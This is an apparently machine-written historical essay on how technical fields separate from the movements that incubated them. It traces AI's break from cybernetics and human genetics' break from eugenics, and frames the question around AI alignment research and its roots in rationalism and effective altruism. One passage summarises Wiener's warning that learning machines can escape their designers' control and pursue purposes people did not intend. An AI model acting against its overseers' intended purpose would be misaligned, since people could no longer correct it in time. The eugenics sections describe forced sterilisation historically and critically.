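# What happens when a technical field separates from the philosophical movement that incubated it

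## Movements, fields and what it means for them to separate

Some technical fields begin inside a movement with a worldview and a cause. The movement's members ask the first questions, pay for the first studies and take the first jobs, when few established scientists think the subject is worth studying. Later, the researchers may rely on universities, governments or companies instead, and may stop using the movement's language or sharing its hopes. This separation seldom happens all at once. It can change which questions people work on, what kind of person joins, how much outsiders trust the results and how ambitious a goal researchers will admit to.

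Six fields have gone through some version of this separation. In the 1950s, the founders of artificial intelligence came out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Human genetics grew up beside eugenics, the campaign to improve populations by controlling who has children, and conservation biology grew up beside environmentalism. Cryobiologists, who study living matter at low temperatures, shut out the advocates of cryonics, who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them. Nanotechnology owed much of its early fame to the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build machines atom by atom. Longevity science, which aims to slow ageing, has old ties to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits. AI alignment research, technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, also grew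 up among such movements, and people in and around it disagree about how close it should stay to them.

### What a movement gives a young field

Sociologists have trouble defining a field. Richard Whitley's classic definition is a "reputational work organization", in which researchers need the good opinion of their colleagues, and that opinion influences jobs, money and the choice of problems. *The Distinction of Fields* (2019) starts from the claim that no existing definition can distinguish a true scientific field from any other area of study, then draws eleven features from Whitley's account. A looser definition is enough for tracing a field's history. A field exists once a group of researchers shares questions and accepted methods, judges its own members' work and has a regular way of finding successors.

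An incubating movement is a group with a common worldview and cause that supplies a young field's first people, money and questions. Most of its members may never do any research. It first supplies recruits, who can arrive by a path that no university department planned. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical path, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads its books and web forums, chooses a career to reduce the risks of AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading the forums' research in the evenings.

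A young field tends to gain funding and a tolerance for odd questions together. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), written for a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, examines how philanthropists built up young fields. Its fullest case is bioethics. From the 1960s onwards, new procedures such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, which became public in 1972, raised moral questions that most of the medical profession regarded as a distraction from medicine. Theologians and philosophers worked on these questions full time with money from foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation backed the Hastings Center, the first major institute for bioethics. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded a second at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American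 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 percent of schools did.

Bioethics is only a partial model because its backers were patrons and a loose group of outsiders rather than a single movement with a shared creed. Muehlhauser also chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk, and he calls most of the investigations quick and impressionistic. Still, the general finding is plausible: the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres) often work if someone funds them before there are results.

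Finally, a movement gives people a reason to care. In *Island time theory groups and the social production of scientific knowledge*, Parker (2026) treats the small groups that develop and promote new theories as emotional communities as much as intellectual ones. People who think their work may save lives, or a species, will put up with low pay and ridicule for longer than people who just find it interesting. The same conviction can antagonise scientists in neighbouring fields, as Muehlhauser suspects it did in cryonics and nanotechnology.

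### Boundary work

Philosophers have long looked for a rule that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by evidence. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice. Gieryn uses the term "boundary work" for the way scientists publicly credit science with selected qualities to exclude particular people or claims.

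The qualities that spokesmen claim for science vary with the rival. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, competed with the clergy and with engineers for public respect and money. He described science as practical and tied to observable fact when competing with the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when competing with engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs owed little to professors in the popular view. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Science has both sets of qualities, so its spokesmen can choose which to emphasize.

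In Edinburgh a few decades earlier, a whole movement had lost its standing through boundary work. Phrenologists taught that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that bumps on the skull reveal their size. George Combe, their most vocal advocate there, also wanted phrenology to settle religious questions and guide social reform. The city's anatomists and their allies replied that these aims had distorted his judgement and that the theory was too vague to refute. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted Combe's belief that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Combe also invited ordinary people to check the claims for themselves, while the anatomists insisted that only trained specialists could judge them.

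The anatomists won their dispute with the phrenologists. Edinburgh University refused the phrenologist George Combe its chair of logic, the School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and Combe failed to get a phrenological section into the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Yet physiological psychologists kept some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the anatomist who had founded phrenology. This is an early case of absorption, in which a larger discipline takes over a field's methods or ideas and uses them without the original name or purpose.

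Gieryn's third case is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. Some officials wanted to restrict the publication of research that might help the Soviet military. The panel answered that university science was basic research and accounted for a very small part of the technology leaking to the Soviet Union, but elsewhere in the report it stressed how much American technology depended on that science. Scientists therefore use boundary work to extend their authority (Tyndall), keep rivals out (the anatomists) and fend off outside control (the panel).

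None of this shows who is right. Phrenologists were wrong about skulls, but the anatomists who opposed them also had professorships and reputations to protect. When later scientists call a movement unscientific, the charge may be both accurate and self-interested.

### How a movement succeeds in science

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, drew on research on political protest to explain how new schools of thought become established. Their theory covers any organised effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. An incubating movement differs from such an effort in that it may have roots well outside science, though the same people can belong to both.

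They give one condition for a movement to emerge and three for it to succeed:

1. It is more likely to appear when high-status thinkers have a grievance against the dominant ideas of the day.
2. It does better when it can get at key resources, such as research funding, jobs and prestige.
3. It does better the more places it has for sustained contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and academic departments.
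4. It depends on members presenting their ideas in terms that matter to people already working in the field.

The quality of ideas is deliberately left off the list. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser's (2014) interview with him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, Frickel says it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He thinks good ideas are necessary, but that they succeed when their supporters organise.

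The second and fourth conditions suggest why a field might separate from its movement. Donors who share a cause can pay for the first ten researchers, but permanent posts for several hundred usually have to come from institutions that do not share it. Language that attracts believers ("we can defeat death", say) may also repel the neighbouring scientists who review papers and sit on hiring committees, so researchers who want those scientists' approval have a motive to stop using it. This is an inference from the theory, whose four propositions only go as far as a movement winning a stable place and do not cover what happens to its original backers.

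*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that the theory lists favourable conditions but is not a general theory, because it does not trace how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. Arthur (2009), in *Thinking Outside the Master's House*, disputes the role of high-status thinkers, because political and intellectual outsiders built women's studies and Asian American studies in the United States. This matters here because incubating movements often consist of outsiders. Hambrick and Chen (2008), in *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, use the rise of strategic management in business schools to describe a new field as a movement seeking admission. It has to differ from its neighbours, mobilise supporters and build legitimacy.

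Frickel also concedes that a case study gives rich detail about one instance but is a poor basis for general claims, which need systematic comparison. Six histories are a better basis than one, but they cannot by themselves prove that separation caused what followed.

### The signs of separation

A field separates from its movement as it stops depending on the movement for people, money, vocabulary, venues or stated aims. The separation can be partial, and either side can start it. People often misremember or disguise their reasons, so records are the most useful evidence.

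A new name is the easiest sign of separation to put a date on, but also the easiest to overinterpret. American medical schools now teach "bioethics" where doctors once spoke of "medical ethics", and that new name did mark a change in who held authority. But a group can also rename itself to please a funder and carry on as before. A change of funders is harder to fake. The test is whether the field would survive if the movement's donors withdrew, so a single government grant proves little.

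A society's membership rules show whom it considers an insider, especially when it writes a new rule to keep somebody out. Written rules can also open a field to outsiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes written standards, including mandatory sharing of research materials, so that outsiders can check the community's claims. Journals and conferences matter for a similar reason, since a paper in a general journal has to persuade reviewers with no ties to the movement. Hiring also changes when degree programmes and open competitions replace personal acquaintance and the movement's own career advice.

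Changes in stated aims need the closest reading, because a field can leave its movement and keep a moral goal. Medicine exists to heal, and conservation biology exists to prevent extinctions. Both are mission-driven disciplines, which are sciences that openly adopt a practical or moral purpose. A change in aims counts as separation when it alters whose purpose the field serves or the scope of that purpose.

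A wider spread of employers does not amount to separation either. Ahmed and colleagues expect AI safety's adherents, now spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, to keep bringing the community's ideas into public debate. A researcher with a university post may still have got their training, research question and most of their grant money from the movement.

A field and its movement can separate in different ways, and many real cases are mixtures. Sometimes the field leaves, perhaps without a quarrel, as its researchers find other support and stop using the movement's vocabulary. Sometimes scientists expel the movement by denying its members posts, platforms or membership, as the Edinburgh anatomists did to the phrenologists. Expulsion from science need not end a movement's influence, and the phrenologist George Combe lobbied successfully for rehabilitation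 programmes in prisons. In a split, both sides carry on with their own institutions and may both claim the original name. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing who acted first and what each side still had ten or twenty years later.

### Four things to track

The **research agenda** is the set of questions a field treats as worth working on and the methods it accepts for answering them. Conference programmes, calls for grant proposals and textbooks record it. The agenda has changed when a once-central question disappears from these sources or a new kind of evidence becomes compulsory. Researchers can also study agendas by mapping networks of papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped more than 6,000 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics research form two clusters with only fragile links between them. Given papers from enough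 years, the same method could show a field drifting away from its movement.

**Recruitment** concerns who enters the field and how. The natural evidence is career histories, surveys of newcomers and student numbers. Recruitment can change while headcount stays the same, as when a field that once drew people who already shared the cause now draws people who chose it as a good career.

**Credibility** is the trust that other scientists, funders, governments and the public place in a field's claims, and these audiences can disagree. The public in Edinburgh regarded phrenologists as scientists until at least 1820, years after the city's intellectual elite had dismissed them. Each audience's trust therefore needs separate evidence: publication in general journals for scientists, grants for funders, invitations to advise for governments, and opinion polls for the public.

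A field's **ambition** is its largest publicly stated goal, as found in founding manifestos, mission statements and presidential addresses. Private hopes do not count, because researchers may keep them long after it has become unwise to mention them. Ambition can also change independently of the agenda. For example, a laboratory may spend decades studying one enzyme while still saying it aims to cure ageing, or it may stop saying so and keep studying the enzyme.

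### The movements around AI alignment

**Transhumanism** is a movement that advocates using technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Its supporters took an early interest in cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, life extension and machine intelligence, so it appears in several of the six histories.

The **rationalist community** is the network around LessWrong, a web forum devoted to better reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum. *Mind the Gap!* traces AI safety as a line of thought to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

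**Effective altruism**, or EA, is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority. They were early and large funders of work on AI risk.

Critics often treat these groups as a single lineage. *Whose Safety?* (2026) follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in placing all three in a "TESCREAL bundle" of seven ideologies and tracing AI safety's roots to eugenics. The groups overlap in people and money, but they do not necessarily share one doctrine. For example, a donor to malaria charities may have no interest in living forever.

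**Alignment research** is the core of the wider field called AI safety, but people classify it differently. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some regard alignment as a separate camp, while others place it under AI safety or AI ethics. The simplest definition of AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that this conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. Much of the work also grew up outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual community and so avoided academia's drawbacks, though perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Judging whether alignment is separating from its movements therefore requires looking at AI companies' hiring and funding decisions as well as university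 chairs and degree programmes.

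## Cybernetics and the founding of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence, the parent field of alignment research, itself began by separating from a movement, cybernetics. In the decade after the Second World War, much of the work on thinking machines was called cybernetics, a name the mathematician Norbert Wiener coined for his 1948 book. By 1970, control engineers, information theorists and AI researchers worked in separate fields, and few of them still used the word.

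### One science of animals, machines and societies

The central idea of cybernetics was feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. A thermostat does this when it compares the temperature of a room with the setting on its dial. During the war, Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on the harder case of a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, which has to aim at where the aeroplane will be.

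In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow used feedback to explain purpose. Scientists had distrusted the idea of purpose because it seemed to let a future goal cause a present action. *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) reports that the three argued ordinary causes are enough. A machine that keeps correcting its errors will home in on a target, though each movement follows only from what came before. In the same year the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs are active. Networks of such switches can carry out logical operations, so brains and calculating machines began to look like the same kind of thing. John von Neumann called the logic elements "neurons" in the 1945 report that set out the basic design of the modern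 computer, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM.

The concept of information tied these ideas together. Feedback needs a signal that carries information about the result, and cyberneticians hoped that one theory could describe such signals in a nerve, a telephone exchange or a government. They developed this idea at a series of conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953, which the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded and McCulloch chaired. Wiener and von Neumann met with psychiatrists, engineers and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson to discuss "circular causal and feedback mechanisms in biological and social systems". The group added the word "cybernetics" to the front of this title after Wiener's book came out. Although the book was full of difficult mathematics, it had sold over 22,000 copies by the end of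 1949, but the historian Ronald Kline suspects that many more people bought it than read it. Stephan's *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age* takes the sales figure from Kline's 2015 book of the same name.

Cybernetics was both a technical programme, with methods for predicting signals and steering machines, and a worldview. Auerbach (2017), in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, another review of Kline, sums up the worldview as the belief that animals and machines do not differ intrinsically, so either can serve as a model of the other. Wiener added a strong sense of social danger. He wrote that the founders stood in a moral position that was "not very comfortable", because they could only hand their science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima" (quoted in Radical Notes, *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*). Most cyberneticians, however,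 did not campaign for anything. Their common cause was the unity of the sciences, which makes cybernetics a milder incubating movement than eugenics or environmentalism.

### The engineers and Claude Shannon

Control engineers left cybernetics without a quarrel. They took the mathematics of feedback into departments of electrical engineering, applied it to everything from thermostats to automated assembly lines, and dropped the claims about minds and societies. After the 1950s they mostly stopped using the word "cybernetics", according to Stephan, though their main professional body still has a Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. They also narrowed the idea of purpose. A control engineer usually designs a device to hold a target that a customer has chosen, and leaves the customer to judge whether the target is a good one.

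Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, narrowed the idea of information in a similar way. Shannon's 1948 paper "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" measures how much uncertainty a message removes. If a source produces outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its average information per outcome is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin yields one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields only about 0.47 bits, because the result is seldom a surprise. The measure does not depend on what heads stands for. Wiener had been developing similar mathematics, but to filter a signal out of noise and predict where it would go next. He was readier than Shannon to blur the line between a signal and its meaning. Auerbach thinks this blurring brought little scientific benefit.

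Shannon's theory became fashionable. According to *TMI*, a chapter from a biography of Shannon, one paper proposed using it to study birdsong, and mentioning it often made a grant easier to get. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology and psychology or keep to communication by radio and wire. Shannon answered in 1956 with a 573-word editorial called "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had perhaps swollen "to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and that its artificial prosperity could collapse overnight. He described its core as a branch of mathematics whose aims might not be relevant to psychologists and economists. He expected some of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only after slow experimental testing, and he asked colleagues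 for a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

This was unusual boundary work because Shannon aimed it at admirers. He had urged a journalist at *Fortune* to give Wiener credit, so it was not an attack on Wiener. *TMI* reports that the editorial had its intended effect, but supports this mostly with the memories of Shannon's friends. Auerbach's explanation for the success of information theory is easier to check. The theory came with equations that anyone could use without holding any view about minds, and engineers kept using them after the fashion had passed.

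### A new name for thinking machines

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, wrote a proposal for a summer research project on "artificial intelligence". The proposal contains the earliest known use of the term. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, and in 1956 Shannon, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and others came to Dartmouth to work on machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves.

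McCarthy explained the name "artificial intelligence" about thirty years later, in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and sociologists. He had chosen it partly to "escape association with 'cybernetics'". The cyberneticians concentrated on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, and this "seemed misguided" to him. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him. McCarthy and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume to which Shannon gave the modest title *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers disappointed McCarthy, and he wanted the next project to state its more ambitious aim openly.

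McCarthy was writing from memory, in a combative review, and called the wish to escape only one of his reasons. Still, the founder of a field rarely admits so plainly that he chose its name to get away from somebody. Minsky's case was more mixed. He told McCarthy that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him, but that Wiener and von Neumann had not, because he disagreed with them.

The AI researchers kept the comparison between minds and machines and made it the centre of their work. They dropped most of the physiology, all of the sociology and, in time, the continuous signals. They replaced these with digital programs, which store facts as symbols and manipulate them by rules. According to McCarthy, the idea that progress would come from programming computers rather than building special machines was first emphasised publicly at Dartmouth, although Alan Turing had made the point in 1950. Newell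 and Simon had already written a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems by searching a tree of possible steps and pruning the unpromising branches.

Umpleby describes the Dartmouth meeting as the place where people interested in the brain and people interested in programs separated, but the separation took longer than one meeting. Haigh describes early AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions applied to several older lines of work, including research on neural networks. Haigh finds that AI's leaders excluded some of these lines during the 1960s. Newell later recalled that the people who worked on continuous systems went to electrical engineering, while "the AI folk ended up in computer-science departments".

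The field attracted money and students under its new name. Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that the US military was building large command systems with no basic science behind them. ARPA, the Defense Department's new research agency, responded by offering him an office and a budget, and he supported AI among other areas. McCarthy admitted that AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and psychologists. In Frickel and Gross's theory, success requires access to money and jobs, and the AI researchers got both without first winning over researchers in neighbouring fields.

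McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon also trained their own successors. They set up the three leading American centres for AI, at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, just as universities were opening departments of computer science. All four were among the first 11 people to win the Turing Award, the main prize in computing. The field gained this credibility well before it produced the results that its name implied. The Logic Theorist's methods worked surprisingly well on textbook theorems but gave disappointing results when Newell and Simon extended them to other problems.

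AI was no less ambitious after it separated from cybernetics. Its researchers gave up the hope of a single science of animals, machines and societies, but they stated their remaining goal, a machine that thinks, more boldly than Shannon would have liked.

### The laboratory that stayed

The physicist Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the Macy proceedings, tried to keep the whole programme together. In January 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller 2000) describes a laboratory that employed a psychiatrist, a philosopher of logic and a Chilean biologist. Its early machines included the Numarete, a network of light-sensitive cells and artificial neurons that counted the objects in front of it. The cells worked in parallel, while the computers that AI researchers were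 programming worked one step at a time. Von Foerster's group promoted "bionics", the analysis of biological processes and their imitation on computers, as an alternative to artificial intelligence.

Like its rivals, the laboratory depended on military funding. Of the 25 grants that Müller lists for 1958 to 1974, 17 came from the armed forces, including 15 from the Air Force. The university paid only a fraction of the costs. In its first ten years the BCL had almost no teaching duties, and its students supported themselves by working on research projects and followed no set course. It therefore produced people with broad interests but no regular supply of graduates whom other departments would recognise as their own.

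The grants stopped around 1970. The Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed during the protests against the Vietnam War, required military-funded research to have a direct military use, and the BCL had no project that qualified. Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, adds from letters of the time that the Air Force broke up the office that had backed von Foerster and forced out the two civilians who ran it. In July 1970 von Foerster wrote of going to Washington nearly every other week and finding old doors walled up. By August 1972 he was paying the last secretary himself. Specialists who reviewed his new proposals mostly disliked them, each judging from their own discipline, and one who seemed close to the MIT group called a proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". The laboratory closed when von Foerster retired in 1976.

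In 1974 von Foerster introduced the term "second-order cybernetics". Wiener had studied observed systems, and von Foerster wanted to study the observer as well, including the purposes an observer brings to a model. The approach gained readers among family therapists, management consultants and German sociologists, but because of it the movement lost most of its scientific members. The American Society for Cybernetics had usually had fewer than 400 members. After members decided at a 1987 conference to concentrate almost entirely on second-order work, membership fell to about 100, according to Umpleby, who trained at Illinois and was once the society's president.

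### What went missing

The most obvious loss was in research on neural networks. A neural network is made of simple units, loosely like McCulloch and Pitts's cells, but it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. In the 1950s and early 1960s, this work was more prominent in the scientific literature than work on symbols, according to a citation study that Haigh reports. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of the perceptron, the simple network that Frank Rosenblatt had championed. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot, for example, learn to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. During the 1970s and 1980s researchers cited work on networks much less often than work on symbols.

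Neural networks with many layers now dominate AI. In 2018 the computer scientist Michael Jordan noted the irony that Wiener's agenda, with its ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, had prevailed under the label McCarthy had invented to keep it at a distance. Jordan expected this to reverse. Auerbach goes further and credits the cyberneticians with having "got the philosophy right", citing the success of neural networks at Go. That seems too generous, because the program that beat the Go champions also searched a tree of possible moves, a technique like Newell and Simon's, and ran on digital computers, as McCarthy had recommended. Auerbach also praises Wiener for treating minds as embodied creatures in an environment, but that poorly describes a language model that has learned mostly from text.

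The other loss was the question of whether designers can fully control machines that learn, which Wiener discussed most fully in a December 1959 lecture that *Science* published the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with a checkers program at IBM. The program reviewed its record of past games and changed the weight it gave each factor according to which games had been won, rather than only applying fixed scores to the pieces and positions on the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a machine could escape its designer's full control without magic and without being cleverer than people in general.

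In the rest of the argument, Wiener applied feedback to the human operator. To stop a machine in time, a person must be able to intervene and must know that something is going wrong. Wiener compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because the brain gets no signal about the position of the legs. If the machine acts faster than people can understand, they will correct it too late, and the outcome will depend on its original instructions. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that has learned from war games may win on points even as the country is destroyed. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere had better be sure that the purpose they have put into the machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

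Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, but he offered no method for checking a machine's purpose. Few researchers in the successor fields tried to develop one. Alignment researchers took up the question decades later, and *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces today's worries about AI and human extinction back to Wiener's essay.

### Did separation cause the losses?

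The timing makes it hard to blame the damage to neural network research simply on AI's separation from cybernetics. Neural networks flourished for several years after McCarthy renamed the field, and some early AI programs, such as the one for checkers, learned from their results. If the separation did cause the damage, it did so through the boundaries that AI's leaders drew in the 1960s, when they controlled the main laboratories and the training of students.

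Digital computers explain the timing better. A computer in 1956 could run a program that proved theorems, but not a neural network large enough to recognise speech or translate a sentence, and nobody had the data to train one. Symbolic methods would probably have pulled ahead even if everyone had kept calling the work cybernetics, and networks recovered once computers were fast enough and data sets large enough. The separation may have made the years before that recovery harder for network research. A student who entered AI in 1975 learned from people who had defined the subject around symbols, while much of the mathematics relevant to networks was taught in another department.

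Military funding is a weaker explanation for the split than it seems, because both sides relied on it. Wiener refused it on principle, but von Foerster accepted it. The Mansfield Amendment explains why von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) closed in the 1970s, but by then AI researchers had long since left cybernetics and neural networks were already out of favour. Funding probably made the split more lasting. The AI laboratories had a patron who regarded their work as relevant to defence, and degree programmes that gave their universities a reason to keep them. The BCL never produced anything the military considered valuable, and once its Air Force backers lost their jobs, it had no others.

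Personal quarrels played a small part in the split. Wiener broke with McCulloch, the cybernetician whose ideas had most to offer AI. In 1954 he also sent Simon and a colleague a letter, which Kline found in the archives, bluntly dismissing their economic work. The coldness therefore came from Wiener as well as McCarthy. But McCarthy and Minsky also thought Wiener was technically wrong, and would have had reason to break with him even if he had been friendlier.

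Cybernetics may also have declined because of its own weaknesses. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), calls it a science that "seems to have dissolved into the others" because it did not hold together. Control in an animal works very differently from control in a machine, and neither much resembles control in a society. Their common principles are so general that researchers in each discipline could learn them quickly and move on. Insiders had similar complaints. Mead said in 1968 that "the whole thing fragmented", and Umpleby thinks that it may never have come together, since its members stayed in their home disciplines and never agreed on fundamentals. The few university programmes usually closed when their founders retired or died. Kline attributes the decline more to this loss of a generation than to any deliberate change of course.

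The vagueness of cybernetics is a good explanation for the movement's decline but a poor one for the eclipse of neural networks, which were among its most precise products. Separation seems more important in explaining the neglect of Wiener's question, whether a machine's purpose is the right one. To answer it, a researcher has to consider the machine, its operator and what the operator really wants together. Control engineers took the purpose from the customer, Shannon had excluded meaning, AI researchers were struggling to make programs do anything useful, and second-order cyberneticians had turned to the purposes of observers, so nobody was responsible for the whole problem. Yet Wiener's fullest statement of the question came four years after Dartmouth, so the founders of AI did not abandon an existing research programme, and a united cybernetics might have neglected it too.

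In the original entry, Shalizi assumed that scientists had absorbed ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel wherever those ideas were useful. In 2021 Shalizi called that assumption "overly optimistic".

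## Human genetics and eugenics

Geneticists left eugenics partly because it had become a disgrace, whereas researchers drifted away from cybernetics because its general ideas gave specialists little reason to stay. A movement can be discredited within days, as effective altruism was in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by one of its largest donors, collapsed. Human genetics took roughly half a century to break from eugenics, and historians still disagree about how complete the break was.

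### What eugenics paid for

Francis Galton, a London polymath who studied heredity, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His bequest of 1911 endowed a chair of eugenics at University College London (UCL), and the statistician Karl Pearson was the first to hold it. Pearson founded the journal *Annals of Eugenics* in 1925.

The movement also gave Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, his start in research. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Eugenics Education Society paid him £100 a year and his train fares during the First World War for about a quarter of his working time. Fisher read about the new science of genetics in the society's library, and at its offices he wrote his 1918 paper on the resemblance between relatives, which introduced methods for dividing the variation in a trait between heredity and environment.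 In 1933 he succeeded Pearson in the Galton chair.

In the United States, the biologist Charles Davenport set up the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910. Its staff surveyed families, drew up pedigrees for "feeblemindedness", "criminality" and alcoholism, and lobbied. According to *Facing Our History* (2023), the American Society of Human Genetics' study of its own past, the office helped to pass the 1924 law restricting immigration, and its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, wrote a model law for compulsory sterilisation. Thirty states had sterilisation laws by 1931, and over the twentieth century they forcibly sterilised about 70,000 people.

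William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, wanted to keep some distance between the field and eugenics. In a 1921 lecture to the Eugenics Education Society, he said that geneticists and eugenists would work best "without organic connexion". He compared alliances between pure and applied science to those of spiders, in which "the fertilising partner is apt to be absorbed". He wanted to protect a young science and did not object to the aims of eugenics. His argument for separation would have applied equally to plant breeding.

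### The scientific case against eugenics

Many eugenicists blamed feeblemindedness, a loose label that covered much besides intellectual disability, on the recessive version of a single gene, which causes a trait only in people who inherit two copies. If that version makes up a fraction q of all copies of the gene and people mate at random, a fraction q² of people have the trait. Sterilising all of them before they have children reduces q to q/(1 + q) in the next generation, and to q/(1 + nq) after n generations.

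In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett started from an estimate that 3 people in every 1,000 were affected, which makes q about 0.055. At that frequency, only one copy of the allele in 18 is in an affected person, and the rest are in healthy carriers whom a sterilisation programme would miss. Punnett calculated that such a programme would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to reduce the trait to 1 person in 100,000. He was a committed eugenicist and concluded that the programme needed to find the carriers, but opponents of eugenics quoted his figure against it.

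Fisher replied in 1924 that sterilisation would cut the number of affected people by 17.4 percent in one generation and by over 40 percent in three. The same formula gives these results if 1 person in 100 has the trait at the start. Selection against a recessive gene is fastest at first and then slows, so Punnett and Fisher could each choose the time span that supported his case. Fisher added that the people concerned mostly married within the poorest class, which would concentrate the gene and speed up its removal. The renamed Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of his paper, but Parliament rejected the Society's sterilisation bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

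The discovery that feeblemindedness was not one condition was more damaging to eugenics than the slowness of selection. Ludmerer's 1972 history *Genetics and American Society* calls that slowness perhaps "the most biting" intellectual criticism of eugenics, but Fisher's reply makes this hard to accept. Lionel Penrose, a physician at an institution in Colchester, studied 1,280 patients and reported in 1938 that their disabilities had many different causes, both genetic and environmental. He later used Fisher's own statistical methods against eugenics, pointing out that siblings share a home as well as genes, so their likeness exaggerates the effect of heredity.

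American geneticists had begun to object publicly in the 1920s. Raymond Pearl of Johns Hopkins University, once an enthusiast, wrote in 1927 that eugenics had become a "mingled mess of ill-grounded and uncritical sociology, economics, anthropology, and politics". Ludmerer finds that geneticists disliked the racial hostility of the immigration campaign as much as its bad science, and both complaints were in print before Hitler took power.

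### The effect of Nazi policy

Germany's 1933 sterilisation law drew on Laughlin's model, and some American eugenicists praised it. That year the regime also dismissed about 3,000 scholars for racial or political reasons. The Columbia University geneticist L. C. Dunn, who had seen the results in Germany, wrote in 1935 that the incomplete knowledge of the day had been "embalmed in law", leaving no way to correct it. Several American geneticists worked to find posts for the refugees. The Eugenics Record Office closed in 1939, after a committee of its parent body, the Carnegie Institution, found that the office's research relied too heavily on anecdote.

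British geneticists were slower to act collectively. In 1934, with Nazi claims about "Jewish blood" in mind, a member of their professional organisation, the Genetical Society, proposed letting its committee comment on heredity in the press. The members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five. Their president, J. B. S. Haldane, opposed the Nazis in public but feared that a protest would split the society. Bateson's principle of staying out of applied questions had kept geneticists at a distance from the eugenicists, but now it also kept them from contradicting eugenicists' claims.

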